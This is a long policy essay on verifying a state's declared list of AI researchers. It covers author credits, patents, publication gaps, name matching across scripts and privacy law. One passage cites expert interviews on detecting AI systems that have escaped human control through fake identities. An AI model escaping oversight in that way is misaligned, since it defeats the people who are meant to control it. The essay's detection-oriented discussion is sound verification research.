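Some leading developers still name their staff. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026) lists the contributors to Google's Gemma 4, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. DeepSeek published author lists for V4 in the spring and for V4.1-Flash in September. Anyone can download these models. Google's flagship, Gemini, is a separate model, and people who worked only on Gemini would have no reason to appear in Gemma's credits.

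The Economist suggests that China's open models may encourage their developers to publish, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. If so, public credits will be more useful for checking China's list than America's, whereas LinkedIn is more useful for checking America's. Unofficial lists sometimes fill a gap, as when somebody leaked the names of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory when the company announced it in June 2025.

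DeepSeek's lists also show who has left, because an asterisk marks former staff. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has asterisks beside Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo, who had been authors of all the company's early papers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds asterisks for Chengda Lu and Guanting Chen, so both probably left between the two papers. A verifier can date some departures to within a few months, but must still find out where the people went. Several other authors appear only by their initials, which makes them hard to find in other records.

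### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston used author lists to reconstruct careers. They collected 223 names from five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and early 2025, then looked up the names in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. OpenAlex records the institutions that authors give on their papers, so the researchers could list each person's affiliations by year and track moves between countries.

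Researchers found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201. Most of the 49 with an American affiliation had spent just one year in the United States.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published the pair's update, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4 and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had only Chinese affiliations and 80 had at least one American affiliation. If China declared its AI staff, a verifier could start with those 356 names and ask about any missing from the list.

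The update also describes a steady core of 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so these are the same 31 people as in 2025. DeepSeek's asterisks mark at least three of them as having left. The company credits former staff for work they did before leaving, so its author lists don't reliably show who works there now.

This method depends on past publications, so it is weakest for young researchers. The share of authors with no known affiliation was about 10% in the first study and 24% in the update. A verifier would have little to trace if a state staffed a secret team with recent graduates.

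Some of the reconstructed careers are also hard to believe. The American institutions include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Amgen. Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, supposedly worked at the British branch of Pharmaron, a company that does research for drug makers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appears to have moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although accounts of his life usually place his education and career in China. OpenAlex has probably merged some of these people with others of the same name.

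Such mistakes usually add institutions to a researcher's career history, so the study probably overstates how many DeepSeek researchers have worked abroad. The earlier estimate that American visa files would cover about fifteen of the sixty hidden researchers relied on this study, so it may be too high.

A publication record does not prove that someone exists. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that two invented people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents, sometimes as academic co-authors. Language models tend to produce those names together when they make up experts. A verifier should therefore give more weight to papers from before such models were common, or to co-authors it can interview.

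### Inventors on patents

A patent lists its inventors, usually with the town or country where they live, and its owner, often their employer. In the United States, an inventor must have helped to conceive the invention, and deliberately naming the wrong people can make the patent unenforceable. Lawyers therefore have a reason to get the names right, and being named on a patent is better evidence of someone's work than one of 1,254 credits.

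Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so a verifier searching in December 2026 would see little that companies filed after June 2025. An American applicant who does not seek protection abroad can ask the patent office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent. Inventors can also ask the European and Chinese offices to leave out their names.

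Governments can keep an application secret for much longer. If a US defence agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office issues a secrecy order, which it can renew every year. Several thousand of these orders are in force. China has a separate procedure for secret patents. The practice dates back to at least the 1930s, when the physicist Leo Szilard patented his ideas for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

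A secret AI project might have no reason to file for patents. A patent must explain the invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it, and its owner would struggle to prove that a rival had used a training method in a private data centre. AI companies therefore keep many of their training methods and data as trade secrets. American courts also reject some patents on algorithms as abstract ideas.

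Patent counts are a poor guide to the number of frontier researchers. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, counted about 38,000 generative AI inventions from China between 2014 and 2023 and about 6,000 from the United States, but few people would conclude that China had six times as many people building frontier models.

Old patents are more useful for finding out what a particular person can do. If one of the invented state's sixty "maintenance engineers" had patented a way to connect thousands of AI chips in 2023, the verifier would have good reason to doubt the job title.

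### Code and conferences

Public code sometimes shows what people do in more detail than a model's credits. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes, stores a name, an email address and a time with each change. A work email address reveals the employer, though users can enter any name, address or date. *DeepSeek-V4* cites DeepGEMM, a public code library that speeds up the matrix calculations language models rely on, and names five people as the library's authors. A verifier could infer that these five specialise in making models run efficiently, which an alphabetical list of the model's authors would not show.

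Conference programmes list each author's institution at the time. Many AI conferences also use OpenReview, a website that asks authors for their employment history so that organisers can avoid assigning papers to reviewers with a conflict of interest. Much of this history is public.

These records cover some groups better than others. The Economist notes that Chinese academics may have more reason to present at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because they often need papers there to be promoted. A roster drawn from conference programmes could therefore overrepresent Chinese academics and miss researchers at American companies who no longer publish.

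### Flerov and the missing fission papers

A verifier can also notice when people stop publishing. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. In 1942, while serving in the army, he searched foreign physics journals for work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found nothing from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years. He concluded that all three must be working on a bomb and, according to the Nuclear Museum, wrote to Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov in support of nuclear research.

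Flerov was right about Britain and the United States. American physicists had begun to withhold papers that might help Germany in 1940. APS News (2024) describes how the editor of *Physical Review* handled these papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, after the war. The papers eventually showed who had done the work and when, but years too late to help anyone detect the project.

Flerov was less accurate about Germany. It had a secret uranium programme, but in 1942 its army decided that the research would not produce a bomb in time for the war and gave up control of it. He could not tell from the absence of papers that the American project was expanding while the German one was losing support.

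Soviet spies had warned Moscow before Flyorov wrote his letter. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, they reported the British and American nuclear efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. The missing papers therefore supported what Soviet intelligence already had reason to believe. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* connects Flyorov's recall from the front in 1943 with intelligence that confirmed the Western project.

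Flerov's inference was persuasive because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and the many laboratories publishing on it all stopped while the journals went on printing other research. Many physicists had moved to radar and other military work during the war, but that would not easily explain such a complete silence on one subject.

### When a missing trace means something

Investigators now apply similar reasoning to individuals. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about using public information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One said that finding no trace of a person, not even an email address in a data breach, was "suspicious in itself", which would not have been true ten years earlier.

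Bollinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with fake identities, so this finding bears most directly on false entries. If a state lists a 35-year-old researcher with no papers, profile or old email address, the verifier should check whether the person exists. The absence is not proof of a false entry, because some people guard their privacy carefully. AI can also now create a convincing history for someone who does not exist. Bollinger and colleagues recommend using missing traces to decide whom to investigate, because false alarms are common.

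False alarms would be even more common among people who have stopped publishing. Suppose all 60 hidden researchers publish nothing for a year after leaving the invented state's declared AI companies, and 60% of the other 240 people who left also publish nothing. The verifier would still have to investigate 204 of the original 300 people, a cut of less than a third, and 60 of those 204 would be hidden researchers.

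Many of the 144 innocent people would have ordinary reasons. Commercial secrecy is probably the most common, since researchers tend to publish less after moving into industry. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. A new job can have the same effect, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers keep moving between leading laboratories. Some contracts bar people from joining a competitor for up to a year while their old employer keeps paying them. Others are on parental leave, are ill or have become managers.

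A shorter list of credits on a company's next model would also be ambiguous, because the missing staff might have joined a secret team or AI might be doing more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of people needed to develop a model, which would also weaken all checks on staff.

A gap in publishing is stronger evidence when it affects a whole group. Suppose ten researchers in the invented state all worked on the same narrow problem, and each had an even chance of publishing nothing in a given year. If their reasons were unrelated, all ten would publish nothing in the same year only about once in a thousand years. But a new company policy could stop all ten from publishing at once, so the verifier would first need to compare them with colleagues who work on other subjects. If everyone at the company had stopped publishing, commercial secrecy would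 be a good explanation. If only those ten had stopped, and they had also left the company, the verifier would have much better reason to ask where they now work.

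## How are the same people matched across records, languages and scripts?

Before a verifier can ask where those ten researchers now work, it has to establish whether the name on an old paper and the name in a payroll or visa file belong to the same person. A *missed match*, which leaves one person's records unlinked, can make an honestly listed researcher seem absent from the payroll and cast suspicion on an innocent state. A *false match*, which joins two different people's records, can pair a hidden researcher with a listed person of the same name and so conceal an omission.

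### From two files to a set of matches

Suppose a verifier wants to find the 3,000 people on the invented state's list in a neighbour's visa archive, which has files on 100,000 citizens of the invented state. The verifier first puts both sets of records into the same format, with dates in one order and surnames separate from given names. Otherwise a computer might treat "Dr Anna Müller" and "MUELLER, Anna" as two people.

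Comparing everyone on the list with every file would take 300 million comparisons, and a national tax file would take many billions. Most software therefore compares only records that already share something, such as a surname and first initial. This misses people whose surname or initial varies between records. In *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale*, Kim and Owen-Smith (2021) studied 245,755 people who had published biomedical papers, identifying them through ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent number. About 5% had published under more than one combination of surname and first initial. Usually the surname varied, as when "do Prado" became "Prado", but in 8% of these cases the surname and given name had changed places. A second search, such as one by date of birth, can recover many of these people.

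The software then compares each remaining pair field by field and gives it a score. It accepts pairs with high scores, rejects those with low scores and leaves the rest for a person to review. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out this procedure in 1969. As *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains, they showed that for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, the procedure leaves the fewest possible pairs for human review.

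### The arithmetic of a match

Each field's score depends on *m*, the chance that the field agrees in two records of the same person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees in records of two different people. Typing errors and name changes lower *m*, while values that many people share raise *u*. When a field agrees, it adds log₂(*m*/*u*) points, and each point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person.

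Suppose m is 0.95 for surnames. If 7% of people share a surname, as is roughly true of Wang in China, u is 0.07 and agreement adds log₂(0.95/0.07), or about 3.8 points. If only 0.01% share it, agreement adds about 13.2 points. Disagreement on a field adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is negative and comes to about −4.2 points for the common surname.

Dates of birth are more useful for matching than most names. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from Britain's justice ministry, suggests that two records of the same person might show the same date of birth 98% of the time. Two different people born within the same 30 years have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a date of birth, so agreement adds about 13.3 points to the match score.

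The verifier also has to allow for the number of wrong files. If one of the 100,000 files belongs to the listed person, the odds that a given file is theirs start at 1 to 99,999, or −16.6 points.

| Evidence | Surname shared by 7% | Surname shared by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| One correct file among 100,000 | −16.61 | −16.61 |
| Surname agrees | +3.76 | +13.21 |
| Date of birth agrees | +13.26 | +13.26 |
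| Total | +0.41 | +9.86 |
| Probability of a match | 57% | 99.9% |

The same two agreements are nearly conclusive for the rare surname but give only a 57% chance of a match for the common one. If the records also agreed on a given name that 1% of people share, that would add 6.6 points and raise the chance to about 99%.

That last step assumes that surnames and given names occur independently, but they often don't. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the example of "Mohammed Khan", a fairly common full name even though neither part is especially common by itself. Software should therefore use the frequency of the full name where it can. The starting score also assumes that the listed person has a file in the archive. If the person has never applied for a visa, even the best-scoring file belongs to someone else.

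### Many Wang Weis

Chinese names are hard to match because a small number of surnames cover most of the population. According to China Daily's *Over 30% Chinese share five leading surnames* (2021), 30.8% of people have the surname Wang, Li, Zhang, Liu or Chen. CGTN's *Wang remains the most common surname in China* (2020), citing police ministry data, reports that the 100 most common surnames cover 85.9%. Many people also share a full name. Shine's *China announces most popular names of 2019* counts 287,101 people called Wang Wei and nearly 300,000 called Zhang Wei.

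Those official figures count names in Chinese characters. Foreign records usually contain only pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, without the tones. Characters that sound alike are then spelled the same, so 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become Wang Wei. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) converted 81,177 different author names from Chinese physics journals to pinyin, which left only 68,601 different names. The paper also notes that "Y. Wang" appeared to be the world's most prolific scientist in 2011, with 11 papers a day, because a database had merged hundreds of people.

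One person can also have several names. Chinese names put the surname first, but Western journals often put it last, and a database may not record which order an author used. Most Chinese people have no middle name to help tell them apart. Many who study or work abroad adopt an English given name, so the Wang Wei in a passport may be Kevin Wang on LinkedIn. Spelling also varies by place. The surname 王 is spelled Wang in Beijing and usually Wong in Hong Kong, where the different surname 黄 is also spelled Wong.

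A verifier can reduce the confusion by finding each person's name in its original script. *Scholar Name Disambiguation with Search-enhanced LLM Across Language* (2024) describes a system that translates the available information about a scholar's institution, searches the web for news and CVs, and uses a language model to pick out the scholar's name in the original script. This should work well for a professor with a university web page, but less well for a young engineer at a private company.

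### Korean, Arabic and Cyrillic spellings

Korean names are hard to match because more than 40% of South Koreans have the surname Kim, Lee or Park, and people choose their own spellings in Latin letters. The surname 이 can be written Lee, Yi, Rhee or I, and brothers may spell it differently.

Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so whoever converts a name into Latin letters has to supply them. The same man may appear as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, depending partly on whether the clerk learned English or French. The prefix "al-" may stand alone, join the surname or disappear. Kim and Owen-Smith found that strict matching on surnames and all initials was especially likely to count one author with an Arab, Turkish or Hispanic name as several people.

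The Latin spelling of a Cyrillic name depends on which conversion system someone used and when. A Russian woman called Юлия may publish as Yulia or Julia but appear as Iuliia in her passport. The physicist who noticed the missing fission papers appears in English texts as both Flerov and Flyorov, because Russian printers often leave the two dots off the letter ё. A Ukrainian called Volodymyr may appear as Vladimir in older Soviet or Russian records.

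Automatic conversion does not reliably recover the spelling a person actually uses. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried five conversion systems on names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The systems produced the established Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of names. A verifier should therefore search for many plausible spellings, although each added spelling brings in more wrong candidates. Even a perfect conversion can show only that two spellings may be the same name, not that they belong to the same person, as *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) points out.

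### What tests of author matching have found

The largest of these tests gives fairly encouraging results. Kim and Owen-Smith used ORCID numbers to identify the real authors behind about three million names in Author-ity2009, a database that groups biomedical papers by author. The database uses co-authors, institutions and subjects as well as names. Its precision, the share of records grouped together that belonged together, was 99%, compared with 84% for matching on surname and first initial alone.

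Precision stayed above 99% for every ethnic group of names. The database was more likely to split one person's papers if the name was English, Chinese, Japanese or Korean than if it was French or Italian. But people with Asian names are less likely to have an ORCID, and the test data contained too few very common names, so errors are probably more common in the full database than in the test.

Matching people by initials misidentifies some groups much more often than others. In biology, authors with Asian surnames made up 17% of all authors but 62% to 69% of those misidentified, according to *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015). *A Knowledge Graph Embeddings based Approach for Author Name Disambiguation using Literals* (2022) examined 50 false matches and found that most involved names such as "Li Y" or "Kim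 S". Requiring full names to agree would have removed all 50, but that doesn't help with the DeepSeek authors who are listed only by their initials.

She and her colleagues tested a method on Chinese names. It assigned two papers under the same name to one person if the papers shared a co-author or institution, if they covered very similar subjects, or if one cited the other. Two native speakers then checked 80 pairs of papers. The method made no false matches when names were in characters, but about 5% of the pairs it joined were wrong when names were in pinyin. It missed roughly one in five true matches with both scripts.

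The pinyin result is probably too favourable, because She and colleagues chose pairs whose names were identical in characters. The test therefore left out pairs such as 王伟 and 王维, whose names match only in pinyin. The missed matches matter even more to a verifier, because the method tends to split one person's records into two people when that person changes subject, and a researcher who joins a hidden team is likely to change employer, colleagues and perhaps subject at once.

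### Matching with language models

Language models can match two names even if they have no letters in common. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, compared standard Fellegi-Sunter software with EnsembleLink, a new method that combines several freely available language models with spelling comparisons. Both linked nearly all of a sample of North Carolina voters by name and birth year. Dasanaike also tested both on matching names in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and three other languages to their English forms. The standard software found few of the correct matches, while EnsembleLink found many.

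EnsembleLink can search a million records for 1,000 people in about ten minutes on one graphics processor, so the invented state's 3,000 people would take about half an hour. It does not need to group the records first, which avoids losing people whose surname or initial has changed.

In one test, which resembles a search for omissions, Dasanaike removed the correct record for one voter in five, so those voters had no correct match. The older software did better than EnsembleLink when each method used a standard threshold instead of one tuned on known examples. A hidden person's name ought to match nobody on the list, so a verifier looking for hidden people should not choose a method just because it finds the most matches.

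Small models can be very bad at matching names in unfamiliar scripts. Gopal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, 601 pairs of names that belonged to the same people, such as a birth name and a pen name. With questions in Marathi, it recognised 35.1% of the pairs when they were written in Latin letters but only 8.5% when they were in Devanagari. It rarely matched names that belonged to different people. Much of the error came from a bias towards answering no. On a held-out set of Devanagari names, a simple change to the model's threshold raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs from 53% to 88%. A verifier should set the threshold separately for each script, using pairs whose correct answers it already knows.

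Training a model to match names can greatly improve accuracy. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) trained a small model on names from the identity checks of Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company. The model judged 99% of 50,000 pairs correctly, against 85% for GPT-4o and 57% for a method that counts differing letters. But the published error rates imply that about 85% of the test pairs were true matches. In the visa archive, a verifier would face one right file and 99,999 wrong ones for each person, so a rate of false matches that hardly affects the company could overwhelm the verifier with false matches.

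Language models may also help to match employers, whose names vary as much as people's. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested language models on the names and addresses of organisations from ten Western countries. The models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and raised the detection rate by 11%. Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because these are hard to transliterate.

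Difficult cases still need human judgement, although people disagree about them too. In a study by She and colleagues, two reviewers initially agreed on 70 of the 80 pairs. To reduce the reviewing work, OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes using one language model to decide whether two entries on sanctions lists match and another to look for reasons to distrust the decision. A person reviews the pair if the two models disagree.

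### Numbers, dates and faces

An ideal identifier never changes and belongs to only one person, so a verifier could match two records that contain it without comparing names. Every identifier a verifier might use falls short of this ideal, and each appears in only some of the records.

| Identifier | Where a verifier might find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passport number | Visa, border and airline records | Usually changes with a new passport; dual nationals have two |
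| Tax or social insurance number | Payroll, tax and social insurance records | Each country issues its own |
| ORCID | Papers and some grant applications | Optional, and some researchers have more than one |
| Date of birth | Most government records | Not unique, and seldom on papers or profiles |
| Face image | Passports, visas, border records and some profiles | People age, and a search of millions of faces finds lookalikes |

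Two records rarely contain the same identifier. The invented state's payroll has a tax number, the neighbour's visa file has a passport number, and a paper may have an ORCID or only a name. To connect them, the verifier needs a record that contains more than one kind of information. A visa application helps because it links a passport number and date of birth to past employers and universities, which also appear on papers.

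Besides dates of birth and tax numbers, an agreement could require the list to include each person's passport number, ORCID, name in its original script, passport spelling and any other names they have published under. The verifier could then find listed people in almost any record. But when it checks a roster of paper authors against the list, it may have only a name and an old employer for each author. If six of the sixty hidden researchers had the same romanised names as people on the list, a comparison by name alone would wrongly mark all six as declared.

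States may refuse to hand over so many identifiers. The lists can be compared in encrypted form instead, but a misspelt name can still prevent a match.

### How a 2% error produces sixty suspects

Suppose all 3,000 people on the list are real, work where the state says they do and appear in the payroll records. If the software misses 2% of true matches, the verifier will see 60 apparent discrepancies, all caused by the software. That is as many as there are people in the hidden team. At the rate of one in five from the Chinese physics papers, there would be 600.

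Ordinary payroll complications, such as secondments and contractors, might also affect 5% of the list. If the two problems are unrelated, about 207 honest entries would look wrong. The verifier could accept lower scores to find more of the missing people, but this would produce more false matches, some of which might hide a false entry.

The errors would affect some ethnic groups more than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 people have Chinese names, and the software misses 4% of them but only 1% of everyone else. Of the 60 apparent discrepancies, 40 would then involve people with Chinese names. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) found that matching performance differed between patent inventors with Asian or Pacific Islander names and other inventors. A verifier that checked an American list without correcting for this would direct most of its questions at one ethnic group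 because of software errors.

The verifier can estimate the software's error rate by running it on people whose records the verifier has already matched by hand, with enough names from each script, but the estimate would be rough. If the software missed 6 people in a sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 20 to 130 missed matches on the full list. A count of 60 unmatched people could therefore come from a completely honest list or from one with dozens of false entries, and the verifier would have to investigate the individual cases to find out which.

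## Which laws stand in the way of collecting and sharing these data?

The verifier can investigate those cases only with records about named people. Tax secrecy, Europe's data protection law, American privacy and security rules, and China's laws on secrets and data exports are all obstacles to getting them. In each of these legal systems, a treaty or a new statute could permit the transfer, but most requests made today would fail.

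### A researcher in Munich

Suppose an international body that checks the lists asks Germany's pension insurance authority whether a listed researcher works at a laboratory in Munich. The authority could find out quickly from the employer's notifications. But it would have to meet several conditions before replying under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable living person, including their job.

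A pension authority would need a lawful basis to disclose a researcher's records. The researcher's consent is a weak basis, as it is for American tax records, and the researcher could later withdraw it. Public bodies normally rely on a task that EU or national law gives them, but no law gives a pension authority the task of checking an AI agreement.

The GDPR also limits the use of data to the purpose they were collected for and compatible purposes. The employer reported the researcher's job so that the authority could calculate a pension. A new law can permit a different use if it is necessary and proportionate to protect national security, defence or another important public interest. Lawmakers could probably justify this for a few thousand people in sensitive jobs. It would be much harder to justify searching the whole German workforce for people missing from the list, which is the check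 that matters most to the verifier.

An organisation that obtains someone's data must normally tell them. A general notice to everyone on the list would do no harm. If a notice would warn someone under investigation, national law can restrict the duty to notify for reasons such as national security.

Finally, the data would leave the EU's legal protection. The GDPR allows this if the European Commission has found that the recipient protects data adequately, or if a safeguard such as a binding agreement between public authorities is in place. The Commission has made no such finding for China, and its 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that sign up to a set of privacy rules.

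That leaves an exception for transfers that are necessary for "important reasons of public interest", provided EU or national law recognises those reasons. It would suit a single question about one researcher. A yearly exchange of staff records, however, would be a large-scale, systematic transfer, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, advised in 2018 that authorities should not use the exception for such transfers.

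### The dispute over tax data

Tax authorities have had the same difficulty. Agence Europe's *EU Council working on interaction between personal data protection and automatic exchange* reports that member states began discussing in March 2023 how the automatic exchange of tax data fits with the GDPR. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether the public-interest exception covers mass transfers such as those under FATCA, the American law on foreign bank accounts. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* records that Spain has since circulated a paper on amending the exception for tax data.

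A solution may come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would add a passage to guide how courts read the exception. Under this passage, important public interests include carrying out international agreements on tax cooperation, even when the exchange is periodic or automated. States would have to provide safeguards, and the authority would have to stop a transfer if it judged that the person's rights outweighed the public interest.

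The passage covers only tax, but the drafters of an AI agreement could ask for a similar one. They should expect to wait, because negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed theirs on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

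Other parts of the package would help a verifier less. The June draft relaxes the duty to inform people in simple cases, such as a craftsman's dealings with clients, but not for employment or public authorities. Replacing names with codes would not avoid the GDPR. The Commission suggested narrowing the definition of personal data, but White reports that the member states refused. The narrower definition would have made little difference here, because a verifier with a visa archive could often identify the person behind a coded entry.

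The GDPR also helps the verifier somewhat, because it lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. A researcher whom the government had listed as a lecturer could discover the mistake and object. The June draft would let organisations refuse more of these requests as abusive. Turki reported on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page in November 2026 that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights.

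The pension authority could answer the question about Munich if a statute made checking the list a public task, named the records and the recipient, and set out the safeguards. Germany would also have to amend its secrecy rules for social insurance data.

### American agencies and Chinese buyers

The United States has no general privacy law for employers, so federal law would let most laboratories confirm a researcher's job to a foreign verifier. California's privacy law covers employees, but it allows disclosures that other laws require.

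Federal agencies face stricter rules. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency may not disclose a record about someone without their written consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers law enforcement requests, but only from agencies under American control. Another covers any "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance by publishing a notice and allowing 30 days for comments, which is much faster than passing a law. However, the use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. A court might well decide that arms control is not compatible with paying unemployment benefit, so a statute would be safer.

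The Privacy Act protects only American citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover researchers on H-1B visas, although separate confidentiality rules apply to their visa files. The Act also bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, unless a statute authorises this or the records serve law enforcement. Publishing a paper is speech, so an agency might need permission from Congress to compile a list of American AI authors.

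A newer rule applies to a Chinese verifier in particular. The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) prohibits or restricts transactions that would give certain countries access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide from the university medical campus CU Anschutz, lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, and gives the starting date as 8 April 2025. The rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, in July 2026.

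The rule applies above a threshold of 100,000 Americans for names combined with identifiers such as passport or social security numbers, and 10,000 for financial data such as bank records. A list of 3,000 AI staff would fall well below both. A search for people missing from the list could exceed them, because it might require the whole payroll of a company the size of Amazon. The rule has no minimum for data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government employees and contractors.

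A treaty would remove this obstacle without any change to the rule. The rule's text, as reproduced on the trade-regulation website CustomsMobile, exempts transfers that federal law requires or authorises, or that take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. Its examples of such agreements include the exchange-of-information article in the US-China tax treaty and an agreement with China on legal assistance in criminal cases. Another exemption covers the official business of the US government.

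Without a treaty, China could not get around the rule by pressuring an American company's Chinese subsidiary. The rule exempts payroll and personnel data that the parent company sends to the subsidiary for ordinary administration. In one of its examples, the exemption does not apply because the parent opens its databases to the subsidiary to satisfy an order under the national security laws of the subsidiary's country.

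### Chinese rules on data exports

Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law and Article 36 of its Data Security Law, both from 2021, forbid anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Under the Data Security Law, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000. An international verification body might not count as either kind of body, but few Chinese companies would risk relying on that.

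For other exports of personal data, regulations from 2024 let a company send ordinary data about fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure. The company needs a government security assessment to send data about more than a million people, or sensitive data about more than 10,000. These thresholds do not apply to "important data", whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. If an authority classed a list of AI staff as important data, it could require an assessment for exporting even a single page. Government agencies must store in China any personal data they hold, and must assess the security of any export.

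The Personal Information Protection Law also allows personal data to be sent abroad under the conditions of a treaty China has joined, instead of the law's own conditions. A ratified AI agreement could therefore allow the records to be shared, provided that it also authorised government agencies to answer requests for them. China could arrange this faster than Germany or the United States, where courts or legislators might object, but it could also stop cooperating faster.

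Secrecy law would be harder to deal with. China's state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence, and a 2024 revision added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The staff roster of a military AI institute would almost certainly be secret. Passing state secrets abroad can lead to life imprisonment and, in the gravest cases, execution.

China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers secrets and other documents and data "related to national security and interests". That wording is broad enough to cover an employee who confirms to a foreign verifier where a former colleague works. An agreement would need a clause stating that cooperation with the verifier is not espionage, and China would have to write the clause into domestic law. Otherwise the verifier could not honestly promise its sources that they were safe.

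Foreigners have already lost access to some Chinese sources. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters reported that Wind, a large financial data company, had stopped giving some overseas customers its corporate registry data. Users outside mainland China also could no longer open company databases such as Qichacha and Tianyancha. CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks that April. The *Journal* linked the cuts to official concern about American think tanks that had used open Chinese sources to study China's military and technology.

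Some foreign researchers have kept access through resellers or partners in China. But the insured headcounts for Zhipu and DeepSeek come from these registries and databases, and a verifier that planned to rely on them could lose access without any formal decision it could challenge.

People who collect such information in China also take personal risks. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does background checks on businesses, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined the company about $1.5 million for conducting "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval. A verifier's local staff could face the same charge just for surveying AI employers.

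### Confidentiality clauses in earlier treaties

Governments have overcome such objections before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires states to declare chemical plants and admit inspectors. Companies feared for their trade secrets, so the convention has a separate annex on confidentiality. American law also required airlines to send booking data whose transfer European law restricted, and the EU and the United States settled that conflict with an agreement in 2012.

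| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | EU-US passenger data agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How much data? | The minimum necessary for verification | 19 listed types of booking data |
| Who sees them? | Staff who need to know; the state has 30 days' notice before a new employee gets access | A limited number of authorised officials |
| How are identities hidden? | Where possible, files do not directly identify the plant | Officials mask names after six months |
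| Who watches the users? | The organisation's director-general, who reports to the member states every year | The US agency logs all use, and both sides review the arrangement |
| What follows misuse? | Discipline and possible loss of immunity from prosecution; a commission handles disputes with states | Discipline, and access to American courts for passengers |

The convention is the better model for a verification body, and several of its rules would transfer directly. Its inspectors and other staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A body that checked AI staff could do the same and store each person's file under a number instead of a name. An important weakness is that, under the convention's annex, the organisation is not liable when its own staff break confidentiality. This matters more for AI staff, because a company can recover from the leak of a production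 figure, while a researcher whose address reaches a hostile intelligence service may need protection for years. An AI agreement should therefore make somebody responsible for paying for that protection.

The passenger agreement is closer in content, since it concerns millions of named individuals. It also solved the transfer problem by stating that the American agency's handling of the data counts as adequate protection under EU law. An AI agreement could make the same statement about its verifier.

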